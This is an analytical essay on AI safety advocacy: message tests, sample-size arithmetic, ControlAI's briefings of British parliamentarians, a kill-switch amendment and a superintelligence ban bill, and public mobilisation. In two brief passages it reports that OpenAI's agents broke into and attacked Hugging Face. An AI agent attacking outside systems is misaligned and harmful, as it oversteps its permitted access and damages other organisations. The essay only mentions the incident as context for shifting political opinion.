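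Although jobs were the winning theme, people in Seismic's focus groups rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics. They cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. An advocate who opens with jobs therefore has to explain what a law could do that retraining could not.

Seismic looked for receptive audiences as well as effective messages. It gave people in the five countries 15 pairs of opposing statements, used their answers to sort them into 20 groups, and identified five groups that were unusually concerned about AI and active in civic life. One of these, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", would amount to 20.2 million people across those countries. They use AI eagerly, worry about its risks and protest more than others. The groupings can help advocates decide where to advertise, but people who protest often may turn up regardless of the message.

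### A British trial with a real petition

The Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial that came closer to measuring action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, researchers measured the willingness to act of 3,467 British adults after they read about different harms from AI. Environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

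The top harm on the index scored exactly 100, which suggests that the scores compare the harms with one another. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act, or that environmental messages produced seven times as many signatures. The essay gives only the overall share of people who signed, so we can't tell how many signatures the extinction text produced.

Both studies ranked extinction last, and their agreement is more convincing because they used different methods in different countries. Their top results are harder to compare, since they tested different themes. Seismic's American study did not include the environment, which came first in Britain, and the British trial had no separate category for children and AI companions. The case for leading with children therefore rests mainly on the American ranking, though the British researchers noticed more anger about child safety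 in written answers during the week when a scandal over sexualised images from the chatbot Grok peaked.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. Present harm moved people more than future harm. Concern for others also moved them, especially concern for people they felt responsible for. These findings fit the protests against data centres, where residents can name the company and the council meeting. The trial doesn't prove that making people angry leads them to act, because people who are ready to sign a petition may already be angry.

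### Why small tests mislead

Suppose that half of the public supports a bill, and that a good message would raise support to 55%. A campaign would be delighted with that, but a small experiment will probably miss it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and they accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect where there is none. The number of people they need in each group is then roughly:

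n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

The first bracket reflects the two error rates, and the second reflects how much answers vary from person to person. The last term is the difference the researchers hope to find. Because it is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Testing one message against a comparison group would take about 3,120 people, and testing seven messages against one comparison group would take about 12,500.

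Advocacy groups can rarely afford this. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted for about 1,600 participants and eight conditions per study, or at most 200 people per condition. With groups of 200, an experiment would detect the five-point rise only about one time in six, so a team could easily discard a good message. When an experiment did detect the rise, it would make the message look about twice as effective as it is, because in groups that small only a gap of about ten points counts as statistically significant.

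The trial the Social Change Lab eventually ran was more than twice as large. If it kept eight conditions, each had about 430 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of nine or ten points. That is enough to separate the top of the index from the bottom, but neighbouring harms could easily swap places if the trial were repeated. Seismic's ranking test collects more data from each person, since everyone makes 15 sets of choices, so its sample size is less of a problem than its lack of a comparison group.

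Splitting a sample into subgroups makes chance findings more likely. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons between messages that work equally well, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck. Some early work in AI safety divided audiences by party. Ben's Bites summarises a complaint by the critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt that campaigners had found "dangerous AI" to work better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Campaigners should test a result like that on new people before building a campaign on it.

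If an experiment tests only one text and that text is badly written, even a large sample can't show whether the message works in general. A British trial on climate protests avoided this problem by drawing 100 news articles at random from mainstream coverage. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* compares 2,573 people who read one of these articles with 649 who read none. Researchers could do the same with a hundred extinction messages.

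### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, helping him explain his case and raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and could match the two sets of answers for 89 of roughly 180 people.

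On average, these 89 people put the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 50.5% before the talk and 56.9% afterwards, assuming that AI companies continued largely unimpeded. Most didn't change their estimate, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who said they had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds may have decided in hindsight that they hadn't known much.

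This audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and its starting estimate was already far above the median of 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The study also had no control group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice or from wanting to agree with the speaker, who is one of the paper's two authors. A stronger study would randomly assign half of the interested people to a different talk and survey everyone again a month later.

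Even so, the result suggests that talk of extinction doesn't always make people stop listening. Interested people listened for an hour, and more of them became worried than reassured. The survey didn't measure whether they later did anything about it.

### From an answer to an action

Most message tests measure opinion minutes after people read something, when the effect is likely to be largest. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that disruptive animal rights protests made people less sympathetic in the short term, but that the group's more recent research suggests this backlash doesn't last. Good effects can fade too, so an advocate who wants people to call Congress on the day of a vote should test whether the message still works weeks later.

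News attention fades in a similar way. Waging Nonviolence (2025) recalls that news coverage soon moved on after Geoffrey Hinton said he was worried about the end of humanity. Fortune (2026) counts Jacob Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety from the leading laboratories since 2023. Another was a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Each of these events can attract a large audience for a few days, but that attention does not amount to a campaign by itself.

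*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares two campaigns to argue that concrete harms mobilise people better than extinction risk. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is weaker than it looks because signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march, and a town can block a data centre but not the development of superintelligence. ControlAI leads with extinction and reports that it has prompted many messages to elected officials, but nobody knows how many a campaign about jobs would have produced with the same budget.

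The best way to find out which messages work is to test them where people normally see them. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion to run a randomised trial with more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. A field trial like this needs this many people because very few of those who scroll past a post respond to it. An AI safety group with a mailing list could run a smaller version by randomly choosing which supporters get which email and counting how many in each group write to their representative. The results would apply only to people already on the list.

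### What to say first

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for not opening with extinction. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with things unconnected to their own experience. Parents, for example, can imagine losing a child more readily than an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

This is a plausible explanation of the rankings, but the ranking test doesn't establish it. The research behind the three reasons comes from other subjects, such as cancer care and advertising. If fear of death were the main obstacle, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed too, yet they did better than those about existential risk. Perhaps people find extinction by AI unlikely, or can't see what signing a petition would do about it. The reason matters because an advocate would respond to disbelief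 with better evidence and to helplessness with a clearer request.

It is also unclear whether years of warnings have made the public less concerned. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Seismic as finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and Scala, who work at Seismic, say that concern has held steady at around 60%. Until someone reconciles the two accounts, advocates shouldn't claim that extinction messages have backfired.

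The first argument for saying it anyway is that a campaign about electricity bills may produce only a law about electricity bills. Such a law, or a ban on companion chatbots for children, would not stop a company from training a system it can't control. The essay answers that narrow harms can lead to broad laws. After the death of Molly Russell, a British girl to whom Instagram had recommended harmful content, a campaign over her case contributed to the Online Safety Act, which covers far more. The essay argues that the requirements and institutions such laws create, including testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, partly overlap with what rules for frontier AI would need, but it concedes that this is its least proven claim.

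No experiment described here followed people from one issue to the other, so whether a parent who joins over chatbots will later support licences for frontier models remains a guess. The closest evidence is about the reverse, whether warnings about extinction distract people from harms already happening, as critics had argued. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 American and British participants. According to the essay's summary, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. The sample size matters because a small study could easily have missed a distraction effect. The results suggest that advocates can mention extinction without reducing concern about discrimination or jobs.

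The other objection is about honesty. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposes most of what AI safety groups want, writes in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, even though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. This is a serious charge against a group that privately fears extinction and campaigns only about water use, but a weaker one against a group that worries about both and says so. None of these studies measured how much trust advocates lose when an audience later discovers their larger concern, although opponents such as Ng are willing to point it out.

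An advocate could avoid much of the problem by starting with a concrete harm and explaining the larger fear in the same conversation. Seismic's test didn't measure how well this works, because it presented each message separately. The right order may differ by audience. The essay that advises against mentioning extinction in the first sentence to the public acknowledges that ControlAI successfully used the extinction message with more than a hundred British parliamentarians.

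Which messages work may also have changed since these tests. Trippenbach and colleagues consider a counterexample to their theory, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and moved public opinion. They reply that its viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the Second World War. By the same reasoning, warnings about loss of control should become more persuasive once people have a real case to think of. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may be such a case, and it happened nine months after Seismic ran its ranking test.

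## Briefing lawmakers and their staff

In a private meeting, an advocate can respond to the person in the room instead of relying on a message meant for millions, and can ask for something at the end. ControlAI's British campaign is the best-documented example in AI safety. Its policy adviser García briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs from the elected House of Commons, a similar share were peers from the unelected House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

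### From a cold email to a signature

García first looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. Emailing strangers worked better than she had expected. Busy lawmakers often miss the first two emails, so she kept following up. She reports that nobody got angry and some people thanked her.

Before a meeting, García checks what the lawmaker has said about AI in Hansard, the official record of debates. Two advisers usually give the briefing, which takes about 45 minutes. They explain why experts are worried, and they bring press articles and a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 79% of respondents supported creating a British AI regulator. Then they ask the lawmaker to sign a public statement. Parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so García judges it by what they do next, such as signing, offering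 to sponsor an event or introducing her to a colleague. She tries to ask for an introduction at every meeting.

Lawmakers who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The statement does not call for a ban, although ControlAI wants one. Labour promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, according to a House of Lords Library briefing, so a Labour MP could sign without contradicting party policy. One in three of the lawmakers García met signed, although people had told her at the outset that none would put their name to wording as strong as the statement's opening reference to extinction.

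### Why short-staffed offices accept help

An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. García estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Several had often heard from technology companies about AI's benefits and were glad to ask someone else "silly questions".

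The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff proposed a theory in 2006 that helps to explain this welcome, describing lobbying as a legislative subsidy. In their account, legislators care about more issues than their offices have time for. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text or news about where other members stand reduces the work one issue requires, so the legislator can do more about it without changing their views.

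Suppose an office can spare 10 hours a month for a new subject, and preparing an amendment from scratch takes 60 hours, or six months of that time. If an advocacy group supplies research and a draft that reduce the office's work to 10 hours, the amendment is ready in one month. But this doesn't help a legislator who doesn't want the amendment, so the theory predicts that lobbyists will mostly work with legislators who already agree with them.

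ControlAI's cold briefings don't fit that prediction, because García was trying to persuade people who had no settled view. ControlAI provides the subsidy later, when it drafts amendments for supporters or helps them prepare for debates.

An office that relies on outsiders for facts can't easily check those facts. In a Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a signatory, told peers that Amodei "admits that we understand only 3%" of how current AI systems work (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He left out Amodei's "maybe", and nobody in the debate corrected him. Peers can also consult Parliament's own researchers. In its briefing for another debate that month, the House of Lords Library described ControlAI's proposals alongside those of other organisations, and warned that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant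 risk.

### Whether lawmakers respond to information

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what kind of email gets a legislator's attention. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States about AI policy. Some offices received a story, others received expert information, and a comparison group received only background about the think tank. Compared with that group, engagement was 34% higher for the story and 28% higher for the expert information.

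These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices in the comparison group had engaged, about 13 would have engaged with either of the other emails. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) therefore treats stories and expert information as equally persuasive. But engaging with an email doesn't commit an office to anything, and Schiff and Schiff ran the study in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

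They found higher engagement in more professional legislatures, which generally have more staff and longer sessions. This is some evidence against the idea that the neediest offices welcome help most. Offices may need staff with time to read an email before they can benefit from it. Engagement was also higher in states with less experience of AI policy, which fits the subsidy theory better.

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, ran an experiment closer to a real briefing, which he described in an interview with the Niskanen Center. He worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators. He randomly varied which legislators received information about a bill and looked at how their positions changed. The interviewer concluded that legislators take cues from their best-informed colleagues and change their minds when those colleagues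 do. If so, a campaign might gain more by thoroughly briefing one respected specialist than by collecting signatures from several novices. But Zelizer was briefing legislators about ordinary bills on behalf of their own colleagues, and they may be less receptive to an outside organisation that warns about extinction.

Surveys suggest that many officials would accept help. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Overall, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may have moved officials further than any briefing campaign could.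 Their support was also easy to give, because 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

Democrats and Republicans in this survey differed more over which policies they wanted than over what they expected AI to do. García found that British lawmakers' backgrounds, such as whether they had worked on regulation before, affected her meetings more than their parties did. Party may matter more as AI becomes a more familiar political subject. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff uses a survey of 129 American state legislators to examine how issues that start out bipartisan become partisan.

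### Counting signatures and meetings

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI reported 125 signatories and more than 160 meetings, according to an assessment of the campaign by a writer who posts as lgonza and a co-author. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Dividing 125 by 160 gives 78%, but the assessment gives a conversion rate of about 48.5%.

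Only the lower figure describes the results of the meetings, because it covers only politicians who weren't already supporters when they met ControlAI. The 125 signatories also include everyone who signed before their meeting or by email without one. If all 160 meetings had been with different lawmakers who hadn't yet signed, a rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 would have come from elsewhere. The true number from meetings is probably lower, since ControlAI's count of meetings includes a briefing for the Prime Minister's office, where there was no parliamentarian to persuade.

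Even the 48.5% figure is weak evidence about lawmakers in general, because those who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the emails.

The rate had been one in three a year earlier. García and her colleagues may have become better at briefing, or the growing list of names may have reassured later signatories. Some lawmakers from the early meetings may also have signed months later.

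Later counts are less precise. ControlAI claims to have briefed more than 150 parliamentarians, which is consistent with 160 meetings if it met some of them twice. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the number of supporters at more than 125.

### Comparison with eight other campaigns

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that its recruitment of parliamentarians was among the fastest and most efficient. Its authors declare a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The authors recommend that donors give ControlAI more money.

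Much of the result depends on which lawmakers each total includes. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, while several rivals' totals include only MPs. The following table uses the assessment's figures but counts only MPs.

| Campaign | Aim | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
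| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Opposition to net zero policies | about 50 | about 36 | 1.4 |

ControlAI is in the middle on this count. The remaining four campaigns are hard to place because they counted members of parliamentary groups, local councillors or voters.

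The table is unfair to ControlAI in other ways. The Big Ask had an estimated 10 to 20 people working on Parliament, while ControlAI had about three. MPs supported the Big Ask by signing an early day motion, which amounts to adding a name to a list. The People's Pledge began with well-connected leaders and a sympathetic press, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum.

The authors also argue that ControlAI had the newest and therefore hardest subject. They write that when ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. But the subject wasn't entirely new to British politicians. The government had hosted a 2023 international summit on AI safety whose declaration mentioned loss of control, and Labour had won an election on a manifesto that promised binding rules.

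### Two debates, an amendment and a bill

ControlAI wants its signatories to speak publicly and then act in Parliament. The assessment credits it with two Lords debates in January 2026. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative signatory, opened the first by asking how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that peers questioned the government about superintelligence again on 26 January. Three days later Lord Hunt, a Labour signatory, asked about plans for an international moratorium. He and Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI for its support.

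Ten peers spoke in that second debate before the minister replied, and about half of them favoured a moratorium or a ban. Hunt pointed out that countries had agreed a nuclear treaty during the Cold War and later a convention on chemical weapons. Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium highly desirable but didn't expect one while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and suggested considering a law requiring AI companies to open their models to safety testing. Lord Markham worried that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop the technology first. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, described the work of the government's AI Security Institute and declined to speculate about legislation.

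Debates like these put a minister's views on the record but don't change the law. MPs had also discussed AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a side chamber where they can't vote on the subject, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) explains.

On 18 March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment known as NC12 to a government cyber security bill, with 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked with him on it. The amendment would give ministers a last-resort power to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, for example if they threatened national security or large-scale harm to human life. Ministers would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence.

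Members of the Lords later proposed similar powers, but the government publicly rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The Cabinet Office told BBC News that Britain couldn't "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access wouldn't stop people developing or misusing AI elsewhere. This is a fair objection to relying on the switch for protection against foreign systems, but a weaker objection to being able to shut down a dangerous system in a British data centre.

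Sobel next introduced a full bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short case for a new law. ControlAI had already hired parliamentary lawyers to write it and had been inviting lawmakers to introduce it. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would outlaw developing superintelligence, create criminal offences with large fines or prison sentences, restrict the precursors of such systems and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

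The bill's definition of superintelligence is unusual because it depends on danger rather than intelligence. A system qualifies if it could seriously damage national security by displacing, circumventing or otherwise defeating the relevant human authorities. A regulator could apply this test without deciding whether a machine is smarter than people. But a powerful hacking system might also qualify, even if it were useless at everything else, and developers would want to know that before building one.

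Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government said the bill was not the right approach, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support, because the government controls most of the debating time.

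Supplying the text of a bill makes it easier for a legislator to act, but also gives opponents something to attack. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, repeats a claim that ControlAI drafted Senator Sanders's American bill in London. As evidence, it quotes a line from *TIME* saying that ControlAI wrote the British bill and "consulted on the U.S. one". Consulting is much less than drafting, but advocates who help write legislation should expect opponents to blur the two, and can at least disclose their help first.

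### What a signature predicts about a vote

Five of the ten peers in the second Lords debate argued for a moratorium or a ban, and four of those five appear on ControlAI's list of supporters. None of the five who expressed doubts is on it. In this small sample, a signature seems to be a good guide to what a peer will say, but it could just identify people who already agreed. The list isn't dated, so some of the four may have signed after speaking.

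Signing the statement is a poorer guide to who will do more. ControlAI had about 46 signatories in the Commons by May 2026, and 11 MPs co-sponsored the amendment NC12. Even if all 11 were signatories, only about a quarter of the signatories co-sponsored it, though some may never have heard about it. The September letter went better. It asked for a ban, a stronger request than the original statement made, and more than 70 members of the two Houses signed. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which may have persuaded them as much as the briefings did.

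People who sign the same text can also want different outcomes. Baroness Berger, who has led the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, as well as guardrails and official recognition of superintelligence as a threat. A minister trying to satisfy her could spend heavily on AI without banning anything.

A contested vote is a harder test than any of these. Party whips tell MPs how to vote, and an MP who disobeys may lose a chance of promotion. In October 2011, 81 Conservatives defied their whips to vote for a referendum on the European Union, but they were acting on a view that many of them and their voters had held for years. ControlAI's 46 or so MPs make up about 7% of the Commons, and probably few of them have faced much pressure over AI. Supporters can also lose their seats. The Conservative Environment Network's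 caucus fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

### Backbenchers and ministers

ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, who hold no government post, while AI companies concentrate on the ministers who decide what the government will support. The assessment counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone outside industry had 28 combined.

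The comparison isn't like for like, because MPs don't have to disclose their meetings. A meeting isn't evidence of undue influence either, since a minister for AI would be negligent not to talk to AI companies. But judging by the numbers, there seems to be a limit to what a backbench campaign can achieve when the government opposes its bill.

In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that couldn't agree how far rules should go or which risks they should address. On 30 November, Burnham came much closer to ControlAI's view of the danger. He told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction, and that people must always keep control of it. He promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, one of the September letter's requests.

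Burnham cited other advisers, however. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had drawn on conversations with the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI laboratories, including Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he relied on the institute's view that capabilities could outpace human oversight, but said the institute wasn't certain. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office before May, under Burnham's predecessor. The four guardrails Burnham proposed concern control, openness about risks, independent checks and public confidence, and don't include a ban on superintelligence.

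### Congress and Canada

ControlAI's claim of more than 100 briefings covers both members of Congress and their staff, which the assessment counts separately. Over about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees met 18 members and briefed staff at more than 90 congressional offices. Eighteen is about 3% of the 535 voting members.

Meetings with staff are still worth having, because aides research subjects, draft text and advise on what deserves the member's time. But a good conversation with an aide doesn't show that the member heard about it, let alone agreed. In Britain, García avoided this confusion by reporting eight staff-only meetings separately from her count of 70 parliamentarians.

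The American bill that ControlAI advised on has little chance of passing for now. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that the Republican-controlled Congress has struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules. In Canada, a single ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and the assessment says these meetings led to several hearings on superintelligence. It treats the efforts in both countries as too recent to compare with other campaigns there.

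Some briefing efforts don't last long enough for anyone to assess them. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for federal safety rules, ran out of money in 2025. Its funding shortfall shows how much such groups depend on a few donors, but not whether its meetings were changing minds. The eight British campaigns used for comparison can't show how often briefing campaigns fail either, because only well-known and relatively successful ones were chosen.

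## Mobilising the public and combining it with lobbying

A lawmaker convinced by a briefing still has to decide whether AI is worth a fight with party leaders, which depends partly on how many voters would notice. Outside lobbying, or mobilising the public to put pressure on lawmakers, is meant to show them how much voters care. The political scientist Ken Kollman explained how in *Outside Lobbying* (1998). Lawmakers can usually find out from polls which side the public is on, but they are less sure how much people care. It is easier to get people to write or march when they care, so a group that succeeds gives lawmakers evidence of how much the issue matters to the public. Outside lobbying can also make more people care, which Kollman treated as a separate purpose.

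### What an office can learn from its post

Suppose an aide thinks it equally likely that voters in the district care a lot about AI or hardly care at all. When some of them get in touch, the aide can update that guess:

P(care | contact) = P(contact | care) ÷ [P(contact | care) + P(contact | don't care)]

A lawmaker's aide might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that voters care about an issue. Thirty form emails might have an 80% chance of arriving if voters care and a 60% chance if they don't, because an online tool makes them so easy to send. Receiving them would raise the aide's estimate only to 57%. The chance that ten residents ask for an appointment might be 40% if voters care and 2% if they don't, so their request would raise the estimate from 50% to 95%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the effort behind messages matters more than the number of messages.

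The same reasoning favours contact from constituents in their own words. Only constituents can vote for or against the lawmaker, and people who write their own messages have at least thought about the subject. Organisers of a British campaign for foreign aid heard in meetings that MPs and their staff were likely to dismiss identical messages because they doubted that the senders held those views.

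That suspicion is partly justified. In 2019 Britain's main anti-Brexit organisation ran an experiment with 119,362 supporters whose MPs disagreed with them. It emailed most of them a request to write to their MP and sent the rest nothing. Of those it emailed, 3.4% wrote, compared with 0.1% of the others. Nearly all the messages were sent only because the organisation asked, though the senders did hold the opinion. The experiment is good evidence that mass emails get supporters to write, but it didn't establish whether any MP changed their vote.

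### Counting ControlAI's messages

The more than 195,000 messages that ControlAI counts to American officials came from far fewer people. For an earlier period, ControlAI (2026) reported more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers from more than 30,000 people, or about five each. This ratio is unsurprising because every American voter in a state has one representative and two senators and can write more than once. If it also holds for the American total, about 37,000 people wrote, an average of roughly 84 in each of the 435 House districts.

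Eighty-four residents visiting a district office would make a strong impression, but the same number of prepared emails spread over a year or more could easily go unnoticed.

lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them British. The British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, and these alone won over an estimated 5 to 10 of the campaign's 125 parliamentary signatories, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings produced about one signature for every two meetings with politicians who weren't already supporters.

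The emails cost ControlAI very little, so the comparison doesn't show that it should stop sending them. The estimate also leaves out emails that made an MP more willing to accept a meeting. Like the rest of the assessment, it comes from ControlAI's allies. ControlAI could learn more by asking supporters in randomly chosen constituencies to write before its advisers request a meeting, then comparing how many MPs agree to one there and elsewhere.

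The Big Ask, a campaign Friends of the Earth launched in 2005 to win a British climate law, got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. That is roughly 300 per MP, compared with about 15 per MP for ControlAI's 10,000 emails. But a long list of supporters doesn't necessarily produce much contact with politicians. lgonza notes that Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from "climate voters" before the 2024 election, while candidates received only 10,315 emails from its campaign.

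### Open letters

Signing an open letter takes seconds, so the letter's influence depends on who signs and what they risk by signing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, and the number of signatures later passed 100,000.

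The statement goes much further than the one-sentence warning of 2023, and its signatories can't easily claim later that they only wanted more research. However, they may disagree about how long the ban should last, since some may expect scientists to solve the safety problem in five years and others may think they never will. A worldwide total is also of limited use to a representative who wants to know how many signatories live in the district.

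More than 1,100 AI company employees signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". They had more to lose, because their employers' investors might not welcome a request for government help in slowing development, and they know the technology at first hand. By Kollman's reasoning, their signatures should carry more weight than the same number of anonymous ones, at least as evidence of what people inside the companies believe. They are little evidence of how voters feel. Amodei gave his September essay almost the same title, but that doesn't establish that the letter changed his mind.

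Coalitions sometimes attract more signatories by removing anything a signatory might object to. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes a joint submission by around ten civil society organisations to an international consultation. Most of them had previously called for "red lines" on AI, but they feared that officials would dismiss the whole document if it named a risk the officials didn't believe in, so the final text named none, not even cyberattacks. CeSIA spent two weeks arguing for including specific risks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. A vague letter may help a coalition get a meeting with officials, but they can agree with it without committing to do anything about loss of control.

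### Videos and advertising

ControlAI has worked with video creators on 14 videos, which can introduce superintelligence to people who may then write to a lawmaker about it. The group says the creators have more than 20 million subscribers combined. Subscribers don't watch every video, so this figure is roughly an upper limit on the creators' regular audience, not a count of the people reached.

Chen and Abramovitch's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* estimates how much viewing time AI safety videos get per dollar. It multiplies views by the length of each video and the share of it that people watched, then by three quality scores, for the audience, how well the video conveyed its message, and how closely that message matched what a donor would want to say. Good channels produced 150 to 300 of these "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar. Paid promotion on YouTube and a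 Super Bowl advert each bought about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, before any adjustment for quality.

Most of that gap can come from the quality scores. Chen and Abramovitch estimated that videos by Robert Miles, one of the first people to make videos about AI safety, were watched for 31.6 million minutes and cost about $1 million. That is about 32 minutes per dollar before any adjustment, roughly four times as many as advertising bought. They then rated Miles's audience 12 times as valuable as an average person, partly because several people said his videos had led them into AI safety careers. A donor can reasonably value that, but it has little to do with pressure on Congress.

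The data were also unreliable. A creator in the ranking replied that Chen and Abramovitch had underestimated the minutes people spent watching his short videos by a factor of ten and overstated his grant by a factor of three. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389 per dollar. He also pointed out that some podcasts pay to promote their episodes, so part of their audience comes from advertising.

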